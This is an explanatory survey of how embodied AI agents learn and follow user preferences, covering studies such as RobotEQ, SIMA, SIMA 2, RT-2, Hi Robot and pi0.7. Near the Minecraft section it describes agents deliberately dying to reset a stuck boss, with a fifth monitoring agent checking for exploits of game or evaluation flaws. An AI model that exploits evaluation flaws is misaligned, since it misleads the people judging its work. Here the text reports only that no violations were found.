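Language models wrote the personal details in MEMENTO and POLAR, and simulated the users in the APRICOT experiments and in the household tests by Liang and colleagues. A simulated user has a complete written description of its preferences and doesn't get tired of answering questions. Real people may contradict themselves, give vague answers or let a small mistake pass, and an agent that depends on corrections would then learn more slowly. Two studies from 2026 collected preferences from real people.

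*RobotEQ 3.0* (Zhang, Che and colleagues, September 2026) asked ten people what they would want a robot to do in 1,800 pictured scenarios. Each scenario offered five acceptable actions, and people could choose more than one. The participants also answered a 78-item questionnaire about their background, personality and attitudes to robots. The study then tested how well eighteen vision-language models could predict each person's choices, with and without a profile based on the questionnaire. No robot acted, and no one stated a preference in a sentence. The study therefore tests whether a model can infer preferences from a person's background, personality and attitudes, which is a different problem from remembering preferences the person has stated.

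The score averages how closely the predicted set of actions matches the person's set and how often the two sets share at least one action. Profiles raised the models' overall scores by 2.25 to 16.81 percentage points. But the researchers tried ten versions of the profile and reported the best one for each person and model, which favours the profiles.

The scoring also rewards models for naming many actions. People chose 2.24 of the five actions on average. A model that always named all five would therefore score between 77% and 81%, higher than the 74.82% that the best model in the study reached with profiles. Some of the improvement with profiles may have come from models naming more actions.

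One participant's results fit this explanation. Qwen3.5-4B scored 58.77% without a profile and between 75.79% and 78.42% with each of the ten profile versions, whether they contained one trait or the whole questionnaire. If the gain came from information specific to this person, the choice of trait would probably matter more. Giving the model someone else's profile would be a good way to check. For another participant, even the best profile lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score, from 55.51% to 51.13%.

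The other study, from April, let people describe their preferences in their own words. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) showed videos of a robot fetching things in a kitchen to ten adults with partial or complete paralysis. The participants then said or typed what they thought of it, and their responses ranged from 4 to 226 words. The researchers wanted to learn how fast the robot should move, how often it should give notifications and how much distance it should keep.

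A language model turned each person's comments into default settings with exceptions and reasons. For example, someone who feels unsafe when the robot approaches from the side might get a medium distance by default and a larger one for side approaches. The model then converted these rules into decision trees that ordinary robot software can follow. Every exception has an explicit condition, so this format could also record that Kate wants tea only when she is sleepy.

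The same people also tried two other ways of giving their preferences. A questionnaire took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average, compared with 6 minutes 16 seconds for free comments. Choosing between pairs of robot behaviours would have taken 153 comparisons, but participants completed only about 41 before the researchers stopped them at 30 minutes. Free comments were less demanding than the paired choices on every measure of workload.

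Free comments had a smaller advantage over the questionnaire. Participants found them less mentally and physically demanding, but on average rated them slightly higher for effort and frustration. The researchers attribute the higher ratings to one person who had just done the exhausting paired comparisons. For three settings, a short questionnaire seems adequate. Free comments would be more useful for a robot with many abilities, since no one would have to write new questions for each ability.

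Two experts found that the decision trees correctly represented all 42 preferences the language model had inferred. Most participants agreed that the settings suited them and said they would be willing to use the robot. But the participants had only reviewed the rules, which the researchers never ran on a robot. Someone who approves of a "medium" distance in writing may feel differently when a robot stops that far from their wheelchair. Three occupational therapists who reviewed the rules also pointed out that the rules wouldn't adapt by themselves, for instance by reducing notifications as the user became more comfortable with the robot.

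## SIMA and SIMA 2: agents that take instructions in video games

Most of the household studies used a single simulated house or kitchen, or no moving robot at all. Commercial video games offer far more variety, since their designers have already built forests, factories and planets with hundreds of objects in a scene. Failures are also easy to recover from, because an agent that crashes a spaceship can restart the game. Most computer games are played by looking at a screen and using a keyboard and mouse, so a policy that takes the screen image as *o* and outputs key presses and mouse movements as *a* can move to a new game without changing its inputs or outputs.

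Commercial games also make research harder in some ways. They run in real time without pausing for a slow network, and they rarely indicate whether the player followed an instruction.

Two Minecraft agents from 2023 illustrate two early designs. STEVE-1 is a text-conditioned policy that takes a short text or an image of the goal and outputs keyboard and mouse actions. For longer jobs, the user gives it one subgoal after another, as *AceAction-5M* (2026) describes. Voyager uses a language model to write code. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) reports that Voyager wrote programs for Mineflayer, a library of commands for Minecraft bots, and added them to its collection of skills while an automatic curriculum set its next task. This let Voyager extend its list of skills, unlike SayCan, which had a fixed list.

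### SIMA: short instructions in many games

Google DeepMind applied the first design to many games at once. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) describes SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent), which learned by imitating human players in commercial games and simpler research environments. The games included No Man's Sky, where players explore planets, and Goat Simulator 3, where the player is a destructive goat.

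The researchers paired gameplay with instructions in two ways. In one, a person watched the screen and told the player what to do. In the other, people played freely, then rewatched the recording and wrote instructions that would have led to their actions (Google DeepMind, 2024). The first method gives cleaner data because the instruction came before the action.

Most of the instructions take less than about ten seconds to carry out. Google DeepMind's later announcement, *SIMA 2* (2025), counts over 600 skills, such as "turn left", "climb the ladder" and "open the map". SIMA's clips are shorter than the episodes in standard robot datasets, which ties the words more closely to the movements. But these examples name only an action or a target, and the player decides how to carry it out.

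SIMA's network combines two pretrained vision models with parts trained from scratch. The part that processes instructions is trained from scratch, so SIMA's vocabulary is limited to the words in the gameplay annotations. At each step, the network outputs a sequence of eight keyboard-and-mouse actions.

When the agent plays, a technique called classifier-free guidance strengthens the effect of the sentence. The network computes its scores for the possible actions twice, once with the sentence and once without, and then exaggerates the difference:

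guided score = π(*o*, *ℓ*) + λ [π(*o*, *ℓ*) − π(*o*)]

Here π stands for the scores before the network turns them into probabilities, and λ sets the strength of the guidance. Suppose the agent faces a boulder and a tree, and the instruction is "chop the tree". Walking to the boulder scores 3 without the instruction and 2.5 with it, while walking to the tree scores 1 without the instruction and 2 with it. Without guidance, the agent would still go to the boulder, even when given the instruction. With λ = 1, the boulder's score becomes 2.5 + (2.5 − 3) = 2 and the tree's becomes 2 + (2 − 1) = 3, so the agent goes to the tree.

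Abi Raad and colleagues tested SIMA without guidance in three research environments, and it did noticeably worse. But guidance can amplify a word that expresses a preference only if training has already given that word some effect. If the network gives the same scores for "chop the tree" and "chop the tree quietly", the guided scores are also the same, whatever the value of λ.

### Many games, one game and no language

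The evaluation covered 1,485 tasks in seven environments. The research environments could report success directly. In commercial games, either a program checked for on-screen text that signals success, or several judges (usually five) watched a recording. Each judge had at least 16 hours' experience of the game.

Abi Raad and colleagues compared SIMA with agents trained on only one environment each. SIMA did better in all seven environments, with an average relative gain of 67%. If a single-environment agent succeeded in 30% of trials, for example, a 67% gain would raise the rate to about 50%. Some knowledge evidently carries over between games. For instance, colours mean the same thing everywhere, and the left mouse button usually grabs or uses an object.

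Other agents were trained on all but one environment and then tested on the one left out. They could follow general instructions such as "go down the hill" but lacked skills specific to the new game. In Goat Simulator 3, the agent that had not trained on the game did about as well overall as the specialist trained only on it, although the two were good at different things.

An agent trained and tested without instructions did very poorly. On a separate set of No Man's Sky tasks, it succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 34% for SIMA and 60% for experienced human players, so doing something plausible in each scene was not enough to do well on these tasks. In the ice-breaking scene from HumanoidToolBench, by contrast, a robot did no worse with a remark about the weather than with the proper instruction. Abi Raad and colleagues had planned for this problem. They point out that a scene with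 a knife, a carrot and a cutting board reveals the task without an instruction, and they recommend scenes that allow several different instructions.

The result doesn't show how much of each sentence SIMA used. The agent without language was a separate network, so the comparison was not a counterfactual test. An agent that picked up only the main noun or verb would also beat one that got no words. For the test instruction "take the pitchfork from the person shoveling hay", an agent that responds only to "pitchfork" will succeed if there is just one pitchfork in view. If the instruction added "without startling him", that agent would ignore the addition, and its success rate would be no lower.

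### SIMA 2: a Gemini model that plays

*SIMA 2* (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025) replaced most of this design with a single VLA that controls a game character. The model is Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast version of Google's general-purpose model, trained further to play games. It receives the instruction in its prompt, along with recent video frames and its own earlier outputs. It then writes text, which can include private reasoning, a reply to the user and a command in a fixed format that a program converts into key presses and mouse movements.

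The largest of the three main parts of SIMA 2's training was human gameplay paired with instructions, as in SIMA. This was mixed with ordinary Gemini training data so that the model would keep its general abilities.

The second was a small set of "bridge" examples, needed because people don't write down their thoughts while they play. The researchers took clips of successful play and had the larger Gemini Pro add reasoning and dialogue that fit what was on the screen. Training on reasons added after the actions probably teaches SIMA 2 to produce reasoning that matches its behaviour, but it doesn't guarantee that the reasoning causes the behaviour.

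The third was reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check. Each task had a saved game state, an instruction and a test for success. Some tasks also gave the agent extra rewards for following instructions and being easy to control, but Bolton and colleagues don't specify these rewards.

The resulting agent can hold a conversation while it plays. In No Man's Sky, a user asked it to look at some egg-shaped objects and report what they were made of. It confirmed the request, walked over, read the on-screen text and answered that they seemed to be plants containing carbon. It can also ask a question when a request is ambiguous. It follows instructions in French, German or emoji, even though its gameplay training was in English.

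The additional training reduced some of Gemini's other abilities. Compared with the original model, SIMA 2's final scores were 8.4% lower on a coding test, 15.4% lower on a mathematics test and 19.5% lower on a science test. Bolton and colleagues call this a minor regression, which seems to understate the drop in science.

### How well it played

In the games used in training, SIMA 2 succeeded at 65% of tasks, compared with 31% for SIMA and 71% for people, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). These tests were stricter than the 2024 ones. For some tasks, the on-screen sign of success had to last several seconds, or the agent had to stop acting soon after it finished. Other tasks were chains of instructions in which every step had to succeed. For tasks that no program could check, five people rated each video.

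The human players already knew the games, but they often ran out of time because some tasks allowed only three seconds. Bolton and colleagues report that the players did better without time limits. The small gap between SIMA 2 and people is therefore better evidence of how they compare at responding quickly to short commands than at playing a game well. SIMA 2 remained weak at combat and gathering resources.

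Two games were entirely new to the agent: ASKA, a Viking survival game, and MineDojo, a research version of Minecraft. SIMA 2 beat SIMA by more than ten percentage points in each. In MineDojo, SIMA could do only two of the 50 kinds of task, harvesting dirt and fighting spiders, while SIMA 2 completed 26 of them at least some of the time. On their first attempts, people who had never played these games succeeded on about 19% of a sample of MineDojo tasks and 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks. Bolton and colleagues conclude that SIMA 2 is approaching a human beginner. They also warn against comparing the figures too closely, because people tended to fail by running out of time, while the agent tended to fail by exploring badly. The comparison is also limited because people are no longer beginners after two or three tasks.

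Without any gameplay training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded on 3.2% of the automatically scored tasks in the training environments, and Gemini Pro on 7.0%. So in 2025, a model's general knowledge about objects did little to help it reach them in a game. The computer scientist Julian Togelius, quoted in NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, called real-time play from images alone "hard mode".

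### Learning from tasks and scores it generates

SIMA 2 can also practise without human demonstrations. One Gemini model looks at the game and proposes a task that seems achievable. SIMA 2 attempts it, and another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, where 50 or more counts as success. The agent then trains on its scored attempts, and the cycle repeats.

Bolton and colleagues first tried this in ASKA with a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries and putting out a campfire. SIMA 2 initially succeeded on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds, it scored above 50 on every task, and its average score exceeded that of experienced human players. Gemini scored both the agent and the players, so the comparison depends on how well Gemini scores. In a more independent test, a person gave instructions to a version of SIMA 2 that had practised on tasks Gemini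 proposed. This version got much further through the game than the original and built a shelter within an hour.

The scoring instructions reward "directedness", which means avoiding unnecessary actions. The researchers adjusted the instructions until the scores agreed with people's choices between pairs of recordings. Like BabyAI's reward for finishing quickly, this preference is the same for every user, but here it is part of a written prompt. Someone could add "and stay away from the villagers' crops" to that prompt, although the agent would need more training for each new wish. The researchers did not test anything like this.

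### The house the colour of a ripe tomato

When told to "Go to the house colored like a ripe tomato", SIMA 2 wrote that this meant the red house down the street, and went there. Its reasoning superficially resembles sensitivity to what a user wants. SIMA would have had little chance of following the instruction, because its vocabulary came only from gameplay annotations.

But the sentence is a task instruction, not a preference. It describes the house indirectly, and once the agent has worked out that ripe tomatoes are red, only one house is correct. "Find me a house for the night, a red one if possible" does express a preference, since any house will do if the red one is locked. If the red house is far away and night is falling, the agent also has to judge how much the colour matters to the user.

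Gemini could probably work all this out in text, but it is unknown whether SIMA 2's keyboard actions would reflect the conclusion. SIMA 2 has plenty of training in walking to targets, which would help if the conclusion is a new target, such as the red house. To move in a particular way, such as approaching without being seen, the agent also needs to have learned that way of moving and connected it with the words.

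Neither the SIMA nor the SIMA 2 evaluation measured whether an agent followed a stated wish about style, caution or restraint, or took account of a partner's preferences among acceptable results. Several of the tests come near it:

- In the research environments, touching the wrong object ended many of the 2024 trials in failure. Human judges were also told to fail any recording with irrelevant actions first, and people lost points this way too, for instance by opening the starship menu when told to recharge a mining beam.
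- Some SIMA 2 tasks limited how much the agent could do after finishing, and its training included examples of standing still.
- Hunting a deer in the game Valheim usually means crouching and approaching from downwind. This takes care, but the game demands it and the instruction says only to hunt a deer.

All of these reward some kind of restraint, but it is the same for everyone and is never part of a plain-language instruction. An agent could pass every one and still ignore a player who says, "Let's take it slowly and not wake anything up."

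A demonstration in the SIMA 2 report comes closer to a standing wish. A user said, "From now on, do the opposite of what I tell you", and then gave a series of commands. The agent went left when told to go right and stayed on the ground when told to jump. For this, Bolton and colleagues paired SIMA 2 with Gemini Pro, which reviewed the recent video at intervals, kept a written summary and sent instructions to the faster model. SIMA 2 alone has a short memory, since a long history would slow it down, so it can forget a remark made early in a session. The demonstration shows that a larger model can remember a rule and apply it, but the report gives no success rate for it, and the rule leaves only one correct response to most commands. The Hanabi games between people and an agent trained on a written convention gave better evidence about a partner's wishes, even though the people hadn't chosen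 the convention.

### Instruction-following game agents in 2026

*NitroGen* (2026), a recent game agent, does not take instructions, so its policy is π(*o*). It learned which buttons players press in which situations from 40,000 hours of video covering more than 1,000 games.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Game Generation to Game Playing*, instead built training data around the instruction. An AI coding agent writes small games and scripted teachers that play them correctly by reading the games' internal state. The teachers' recorded play replaces human demonstrations as training data for a policy called SCRIPT2PLAY, which receives only the current image and the instruction.

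In the generated Roblox games, tasks come in pairs with the same scene but different goals, such as shooting all the red targets or all the blue ones. The researchers run each task's teacher against the other task's success check and discard the game if the teacher passes. Because the scene looks the same in both tasks, a policy can match both sets of demonstrations only by using the instructions.

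Liu and colleagues compared SCRIPT2PLAY with earlier game policies and general-purpose models on OpenHA, a set of Minecraft tasks. The table gives average success rates.

| Agent | Type | Gameplay used in training | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEVE-1 | Game policy | About 70,750 hours | 5.0% |
| Game-TARS MoE-mini | Game policy | About 22,000 hours | 64.5% |
| SCRIPT2PLAY | Game policy | 150 hours | 69.6% |
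| Claude Opus 5.5 | General-purpose model | Not listed | 68.9% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | General-purpose model | Not listed | 74.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | General-purpose model | Not listed | 82.7% |

The small policy outperformed every other trained policy, and it used less than 1% as much gameplay as the runner-up, Game-TARS MoE-mini. The last row also shows that the SIMA 2 finding that Gemini could barely play without special training is out of date. The two tests used different tasks and conditions, so 7.0% and 82.7% can't be compared directly, but general-purpose models can now clearly follow instructions in at least one 3D game.

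SCRIPT2PLAY also did well in five games built on an engine it had never trained on, averaging 0.640 out of 1, compared with 0.064 for NitroGen. These games set explicit goals, which NitroGen cannot read, but NitroGen also plays with a gamepad and may have been at a disadvantage for other reasons.

The paired tasks teach the policy to attend to the target but not to manner, because the two instructions in a pair never give the same target with different ways of pursuing it. The method could in principle teach manner too. A coding agent could write one teacher that shoots the red targets from behind cover and another that shoots them in the open, with a matching sentence for each. At present the policy's manner comes from whichever games it trained on. When Liu and colleagues added running and jumping games to a policy trained on dodging games, its score in a survival game fell from 0.744 to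 0.427. The score dropped because the policy kept moving forward, without being told to hurry, and fell sooner.

Other researchers have worked on richer data and better scoring. *AceAction-5M* divides recorded play into subtasks, each with a waypoint and a marked start and end. *GTAGym* (2026) turns missions from Grand Theft Auto V into tasks and checks success from the game's internal state rather than relying on human judges. This kind of check could in principle also record how the agent completed a mission, such as how many cars it hit.

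In October 2026, a team of four Gemini 4 Argon agents used Voyager's approach and became the first AI agents to finish Minecraft without help. Each agent wrote JavaScript programs to control its character. They killed the Ender Dragon, the game's final enemy, after 27 hours and 2,783 programs. They died 605 times, or about once every 11 minutes per player. At one point all four jumped into the void on purpose, because leaving the area would reset a dragon that had got stuck.

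This counted as good play under the instructions, which made defeating the dragon the only criterion: "Any means of meeting it within the rules of survival mode ...". A human teammate might have wanted a more careful run, but nobody asked for one, so the 605 deaths are no evidence that the agents would have ignored such a request. The instructions also prohibited exploiting flaws in the game or the evaluation. Faldor and colleagues had a fifth agent watch for violations, and it reported none. The server had cheat commands switched off, however, so the agents couldn't cheat in the most obvious way.

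*Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (2026) provides the clearest measurements of style. It tests an agent fighting machines in a video game, recording whether the agent won and, separately, what share of its damage was of the requested kind. The agent normally favours a weapon called the Skykiller, but it follows a request that discourages its use. When asked to knock parts off the machine, it removes about twice as many as in any other style.

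Asking the agent to fight at close range can lower its win rate from almost 100% to 40%, depending on how much weight the style receives. An agent that follows the requested style would therefore look like the worse player if judged by success rate alone. The agent receives both the style and its weight as reward settings, so a player who wanted to say "get in close, but don't lose the fight over it" would need something to translate that into a number.

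## From RT-2 to π0.7: one network from words to movement

SIMA 2 plays games by writing commands that a program converts into key presses. Google had applied the same idea to a robot arm two years earlier. In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) trained two vision-language models to write a robot's movements as text. A single network could now turn an instruction directly into movement, without SayCan's list of skills. How much a request could change the arm's movement still depended on how people had labelled the training data.

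### Movements written as numbers

RT-2 describes each movement with eight whole numbers. Three give the change in the gripper's position, three give the change in its angle, one gives how far it opens, and one signals whether the task is finished. To get whole numbers, Brohan and colleagues divided the range of each continuous quantity into 256 equal bins. For example, if the gripper could move at most 5 cm in either direction in one step, each bin would cover about 0.4 mm.

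This scheme required no new parts because a language model already outputs tokens from a fixed vocabulary. PaLI-X, one of the two models, has a token for every whole number up to 1,000. PaLM-E doesn't, so the researchers gave new meanings to its 256 least-used tokens. When a prompt asks for a robot movement, the software allows only the movement tokens, so the model can't answer with a sentence.

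The researchers included the models' original web data (mostly captioned images and questions about pictures) in training alongside the robot demonstrations, so that the models would not lose what they had learned from it. In unfamiliar conditions, the largest version, with 55 billion parameters, succeeded 63% of the time when trained on the mixture and 52% when trained on robot data alone. For a version with 5 billion parameters, the gain was smaller, with success rates of 44% and 42%.

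On familiar tasks, both versions of RT-2 and their much smaller predecessor, RT-1, all succeeded just over 90% of the time. With new objects, backgrounds and rooms, both versions of RT-2 averaged 62%, against 32% for RT-1. Other tests used instructions that draw on knowledge missing from the robot data, such as moving a can to the person with glasses. The PaLI-X version succeeded in 60% of these, the PaLM-E version in 40% and RT-1 in 17%.

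A few of those instructions resemble preferences about an object, such as "get me a healthy snack". On this group, the two versions succeeded in 48% and 44% of trials, against 32% for RT-1. There were only 25 trials, five for each of five instructions, so 48% is 12 successes and 32% is 8, and the gain may be partly luck.

RT-2 learned about objects and their relations from web data, but it learned no new movements from it. Its weaknesses, according to Brohan and colleagues, included grasping an object by a particular part, such as the handle. It had little chance to learn this from the robot data, because each demonstration was labeled with only a verb and one or more nouns, as in "pick 7up can".

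In one variant, RT-2 wrote a short plan before each movement. Given "I'm hungry", it wrote a plan to pick up a chocolate bar, followed by the numbers for the first movement. One network thus does the jobs of SayCan's planner and policy. But the plan is worded like the labels in the training data, so it would probably still leave out requests about how to do the task.

### π0 replaces tokens with a flow

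The largest RT-2 model could update the arm's movement only one to three times a second, which is slow for a task like folding cloth. *π0* (2024), from Physical Intelligence, also used a vision-language model but added a smaller network, the action expert, which outputs a chunk of upcoming movements at once. The action expert uses a method called flow matching to produce these movements as continuous numbers instead of tokens.

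In training, the method takes a recorded chunk of movements *A* and a chunk of random noise *ε*, and mixes them:

*A*<sub>τ</sub> = τ*A* + (1 − τ)*ε*

When τ is near 0, the result is almost pure noise, and when τ is near 1, it is almost the recorded movement. The network receives this mixture along with the camera images and the sentence, and learns to output the direction *A* − *ε*, which leads from the noise to the recording. When the robot runs, the software starts from fresh noise and takes a few small steps in the direction the network gives to produce a usable movement.

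Flow matching avoids a common problem in imitation learning. Suppose a robot arm fetching a cup passes to the left of a vase in half of the demonstrations and to the right in the other half. A network trained to output a single best guess may steer between the two paths, into the vase. With flow matching, some random starting points lead to the left-hand path and others to the right-hand one.

But flow matching alone doesn't connect the choice of path to what the user wants. If all those demonstrations have the label "fetch the cup", the policy will go left about half the time, probably even if the request adds "keep to the right of the vase".

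π0.5, from 2025, added a second piece of text to the input, describing the next step. If the overall task is "clean the kitchen", the next step may be "open the fridge door". This gives the policy a more specific instruction at each moment, though π0.5 is also the model that almost always failed when a sentence named an object to avoid.

### Hi Robot turns wishes into short commands

Physical Intelligence also tried putting a separate model in front of π0. *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) describes a high-level model that receives the camera images and whatever the user has said, and writes a short command such as "pick up one piece of lettuce". π0 receives this command instead of the user's sentence. The high-level model writes a new command every second, or immediately if the user speaks, and can reply aloud.

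To train it, the researchers cut recordings of robot work into pieces of one to three seconds and labelled each one. From each piece, a large vision-language model then generated a user request that might have prompted it, such as "Can you get me something sweet?" for a piece labelled "pick up KitKat". Because each request is based on a recorded action, it always leads to something the robot can do.

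Shi and colleagues tested the system on clearing a table, making sandwiches and collecting groceries from a shelf. Users asked it, for example, to "bus all the yellowish things" or to make a vegetarian sandwich without pickles because of an allergy, and they interrupted with remarks such as "that's not trash". They ran each method 20 times on each task. A person who didn't know which method was running scored how many of the commands fitted the request and the scene, and how many objects ended up in the right place.

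One comparison replaced Hi Robot's high-level model with GPT-4o. On average, Hi Robot's own model gave correct commands over 40% more often. GPT-4o often lost context once the robot started moving, and at one point output the command "pick up bermuda triangle". The test conditions favoured Hi Robot because its high-level model had trained on data from these robots, while GPT-4o had only a prompt listing common commands.

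The other comparisons help explain why it worked. When the researchers trained π0 directly on the invented requests, with no high-level model, it often went back to clearing everything off the table, as in the original recordings. With the high-level model but without the invented requests, the robot put pickles in the sandwich despite the allergy. When an expert typed the short commands, π0 carried them out almost flawlessly, so most of the failures came from choosing the wrong command.

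Hi Robot's design avoids the difficulty with exclusions. If the user asks for the trash but not the dishes, π0 receives a series of commands that each name a piece of trash and never mention dishes. It follows this kind of instruction well.

The design is less useful for requests about how the robot should do a task. The short commands include some small corrective movements, such as moving the right arm to the left, but the test requests were almost all about which objects to take or leave. If a user asks for gentle handling, the high-level model can pass the request to π0 only in words that π0's training data paired with gentle movements.

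### What goes into π0.7

π0.7, which Physical Intelligence released in April 2026, adds such information to the policy's input. As Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, explain, earlier models in the series received a short description of what to do, and this one also receives labels and pictures that describe how to do it.

π0.7 has about 5 billion parameters, with roughly 4 billion in a vision-language model based on Google's Gemma 3 and 860 million in the action expert. It takes images from up to four cameras, with up to six earlier frames from each, and outputs 50 movements at a time. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 of these before the model computes another 50.

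Training adjusts the network to make the recorded movements as probable as possible:

maximise the average of log π(*a*<sub>t:t+H</sub> | *o*<sub>t−T:t</sub>, *C*<sub>t</sub>)

Here *a*<sub>t:t+H</sub> is the next chunk of movements, *o*<sub>t−T:t</sub> is what the robot has observed recently, and *C*<sub>t</sub> is the context. Flow matching maximises an approximation of this quantity. In earlier models, *C*<sub>t</sub> was just the sentence *ℓ*, but in π0.7 it has seven parts.

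| Part of the context | Example | Setting when the robot runs | How often training omits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Peel vegetables | The overall request | Not specified |
| Subtask | Pick up the peeler | Written by a high-level model or a person | 30% of the examples that have subgoal images |
| Subgoal images | The scene a few seconds from now, from up to three cameras | Optional, generated by another model | 75% |
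| Speed | 8,000 steps | Faster than most recordings of the task | About 19% |
| Quality | 5 | Always 5 | About 19% |
| Mistake | False | Always false | About 19% |
| Control mode | Joint | Chosen for the task | Never |

The subtask is the same kind of text as in π0.5. "Open the fridge door" doesn't specify how to grip the handle, so a subgoal image can show the gripper in place. A separate model with 14 billion parameters generates these images from the current camera view and the subtask, and it generates new ones when the subtask changes or after four seconds.

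Speed is the length of the episode in time steps, rounded to the nearest 500. On a robot that takes 50 steps a second, 8,000 steps is 160 seconds. Quality is a score from 1 to 5 that people gave each episode. The mistake label marks the parts of an episode where the robot did something wrong, such as missing a grasp. Control mode specifies whether the output gives the arm's joint angles or the gripper's position.

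Training randomly leaves out parts of the context so that the model can work with whatever is available when the robot runs. It drops speed, quality and mistake together in 15% of examples, and each separately with a 5% chance, which gives the 19% in the table. It omits the subgoal images far more often because they make the problem too easy. Given a picture of the near future, the network only has to work out which movement connects two images, and could learn little from the words.

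The omissions also make classifier-free guidance possible. SIMA used it to strengthen the effect of the instruction. For tasks that require dexterity, Ai and colleagues use it to strengthen the effect of the speed, quality and mistake labels.

### Learning from bad episodes

π0.7's training data includes failed attempts, clumsy demonstrations and recordings of earlier models' runs, although the usual advice in imitation learning is to train only on good demonstrations. The labels are meant to stop the model from copying the faults.

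Without labels, a policy learns a weighted average of all the ways people and robots did the task. Writing *q* for the quality of an episode,

π(*a* | *o*, *ℓ*) = Σ<sub>q</sub> P(*q* | *o*, *ℓ*) π(*a* | *o*, *ℓ*, *q*)

Suppose 300 of 1,000 shirt-folding episodes are neat and 700 are careless. A policy trained without labels will tend to fold carelessly about 70% of the time. If each episode has a quality score, the network can learn neat and careless folding separately, and a request for quality 5 selects the neat kind. Training on only the neat episodes would also give neat folds, but the careless ones still show how cloth moves and what a shirt looks like after a fumbled grasp, which helps the robot recover from its own errors.

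Ai and colleagues tested this by training eight models to fold T-shirts and shorts. They ranked the demonstrations by quality and speed, then trained on the top 30%, 50%, 80% or 100%, each with and without the labels. Adding lower-ranked demonstrations could make the model worse without labels, but with labels the model kept improving, even though the average demonstration got worse.

They also removed the labels from the full model on four tasks: two kinds of laundry, making espresso and building a box. Performance fell on all four, most clearly in successes per hour. Removing the recordings of earlier models also lowered performance. With both the labels and the recordings, π0.7 matched specialised versions of an earlier model, each tuned to one of these tasks with reinforcement learning.

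These experiments compare models that have labels with models that don't. Ai and colleagues don't report a counterfactual test of manner, which would change only the speed label, from 2,000 to 8,000, or only the quality label, from 5 to 2, and measure how the movement changes.

### Asking for the opposite of the habit

The researchers did run something close to a counterfactual test of the task itself. In the training data, robots that clear a table always put trash in the trash can and dishes in a bin for washing. The researchers asked for the reverse, with seven dishes and utensils going in the trash and five pieces of trash in the dish bin. A robot that sorted as in the training data would score 0 out of 12, and one that chose at random would average 6.

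π0.7 did much better on this than π0.5 and π0.6, though the paper shows the scores only as a chart. The result is good evidence that the words controlled where each object went, because the habit pointed the other way every time.

A second test asked the robot to move a plate from the microwave to the fridge, although the data only showed plates going from the fridge to the microwave. π0.7 needed the subgoal images to succeed. The image model was trained on web pictures and video, so it could probably draw a plate going into a fridge more easily than the policy could work out the unfamiliar sequence from words. Scores on this task are weaker evidence of language use, because four of the six points are for opening and closing the two doors. A robot could earn 67% without touching the plate.

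In a broader test, π0.7 followed 14 sequences of three to six instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data, and again did far better than the earlier models. All the models could handle plain instructions such as "pick up the spoon", but π0.7 did clearly better on indirect ones such as "pick up the object I would use to eat soup", especially when given subgoal images. Across the study, success rates were often above 90% on tasks from the training data and between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot.

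### Coaching a robot through a new task

Since π0.7 follows short instructions well, a person can talk it through a job it has never done. When asked to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it made some false starts and completed only part of the task, according to Physical Intelligence's web post *π0.7* (2026). It did much better when a person gave it one step at a time, such as opening the air fryer and then picking up the sweet potato.

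The researchers then used records of this coaching to train a high-level model that writes the steps itself. On five tasks, the robot did roughly as well with this model as with a live coach. No one had to steer the arm to collect new demonstrations, so the robot in effect learned each task from what people told it.

It is hard to tell how new these tasks were. Physical Intelligence searched its data and found two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer, and some related recordings from a public dataset. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that, with so much data, they can't be sure which tasks the model has effectively seen before.

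Coaching suits some preferences well. A user who wants the drawer closed before the robot moves on can say so at the right moment, and some of the coaching commands specified which hand to use. But the user has to stay and watch, and has to break the preference into steps the policy can follow. A high-level model trained on the coaching will repeat the coach's way of doing the task, which is useful if the coach is also the user.

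### Commands at six levels of detail

Another group looked for a richer set of commands. Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, trained VLAs to accept six styles of command:

- the whole task, such as "put the carrot in the pot"
- a subtask, such as "reach for the carrot"
- a basic motion, such as "move left"
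- a path for the gripper, as a list of points in the camera image
- a single point, as in "grasp the object at [x, y]"
- a combination of these.

They needed no new robot data because they started from Bridge, a public collection of robot recordings with about 38,000 task labels. Other AI models located the objects and the gripper in each recording, and Gemini divided the recordings into 206,000 subtasks and described each in several styles. This produced nearly 2 million commands. During training, the policy received one of the matching commands at random.

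To find out what such a policy could do with ideal instructions, the researchers had a person give the commands, at least two seconds apart. The person got nearly 100% success when free to use any style. When limited to one style, the person did best overall with basic motions, but pointing worked better for objects whose names weren't in the data. Every other style worked better than the ordinary task label.

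They then trained a vision-language model to reason about the scene and write the commands. The table gives success rates for some of the tasks, with OpenVLA (an open-source VLA from 2024) and π0.5 as the starting points.

| Task | Ordinary OpenVLA | Ordinary π0.5 | Steerable OpenVLA | Steerable π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a familiar vegetable in a pot or bowl | 72.2% | 61.1% | 88.9% | 94.4% |
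| Put food in or on a target placed high up | 8.3% | 41.6% | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| Put the watermelon on the towel (new object) | 0% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Put the toothbrush on the plate (new object) | 33.3% | 50.0% | 100% | 100% |
| All twelve groups of tasks | 50.5% | 61.3% | 84.6% | 83.7% |

The steerable versions also used a second, high-level model to write commands, so the richer commands don't account for the whole gain. When that model wrote commands without reasoning first, the overall rate was 66.7%, so about half of the improvement over ordinary OpenVLA came from the reasoning.

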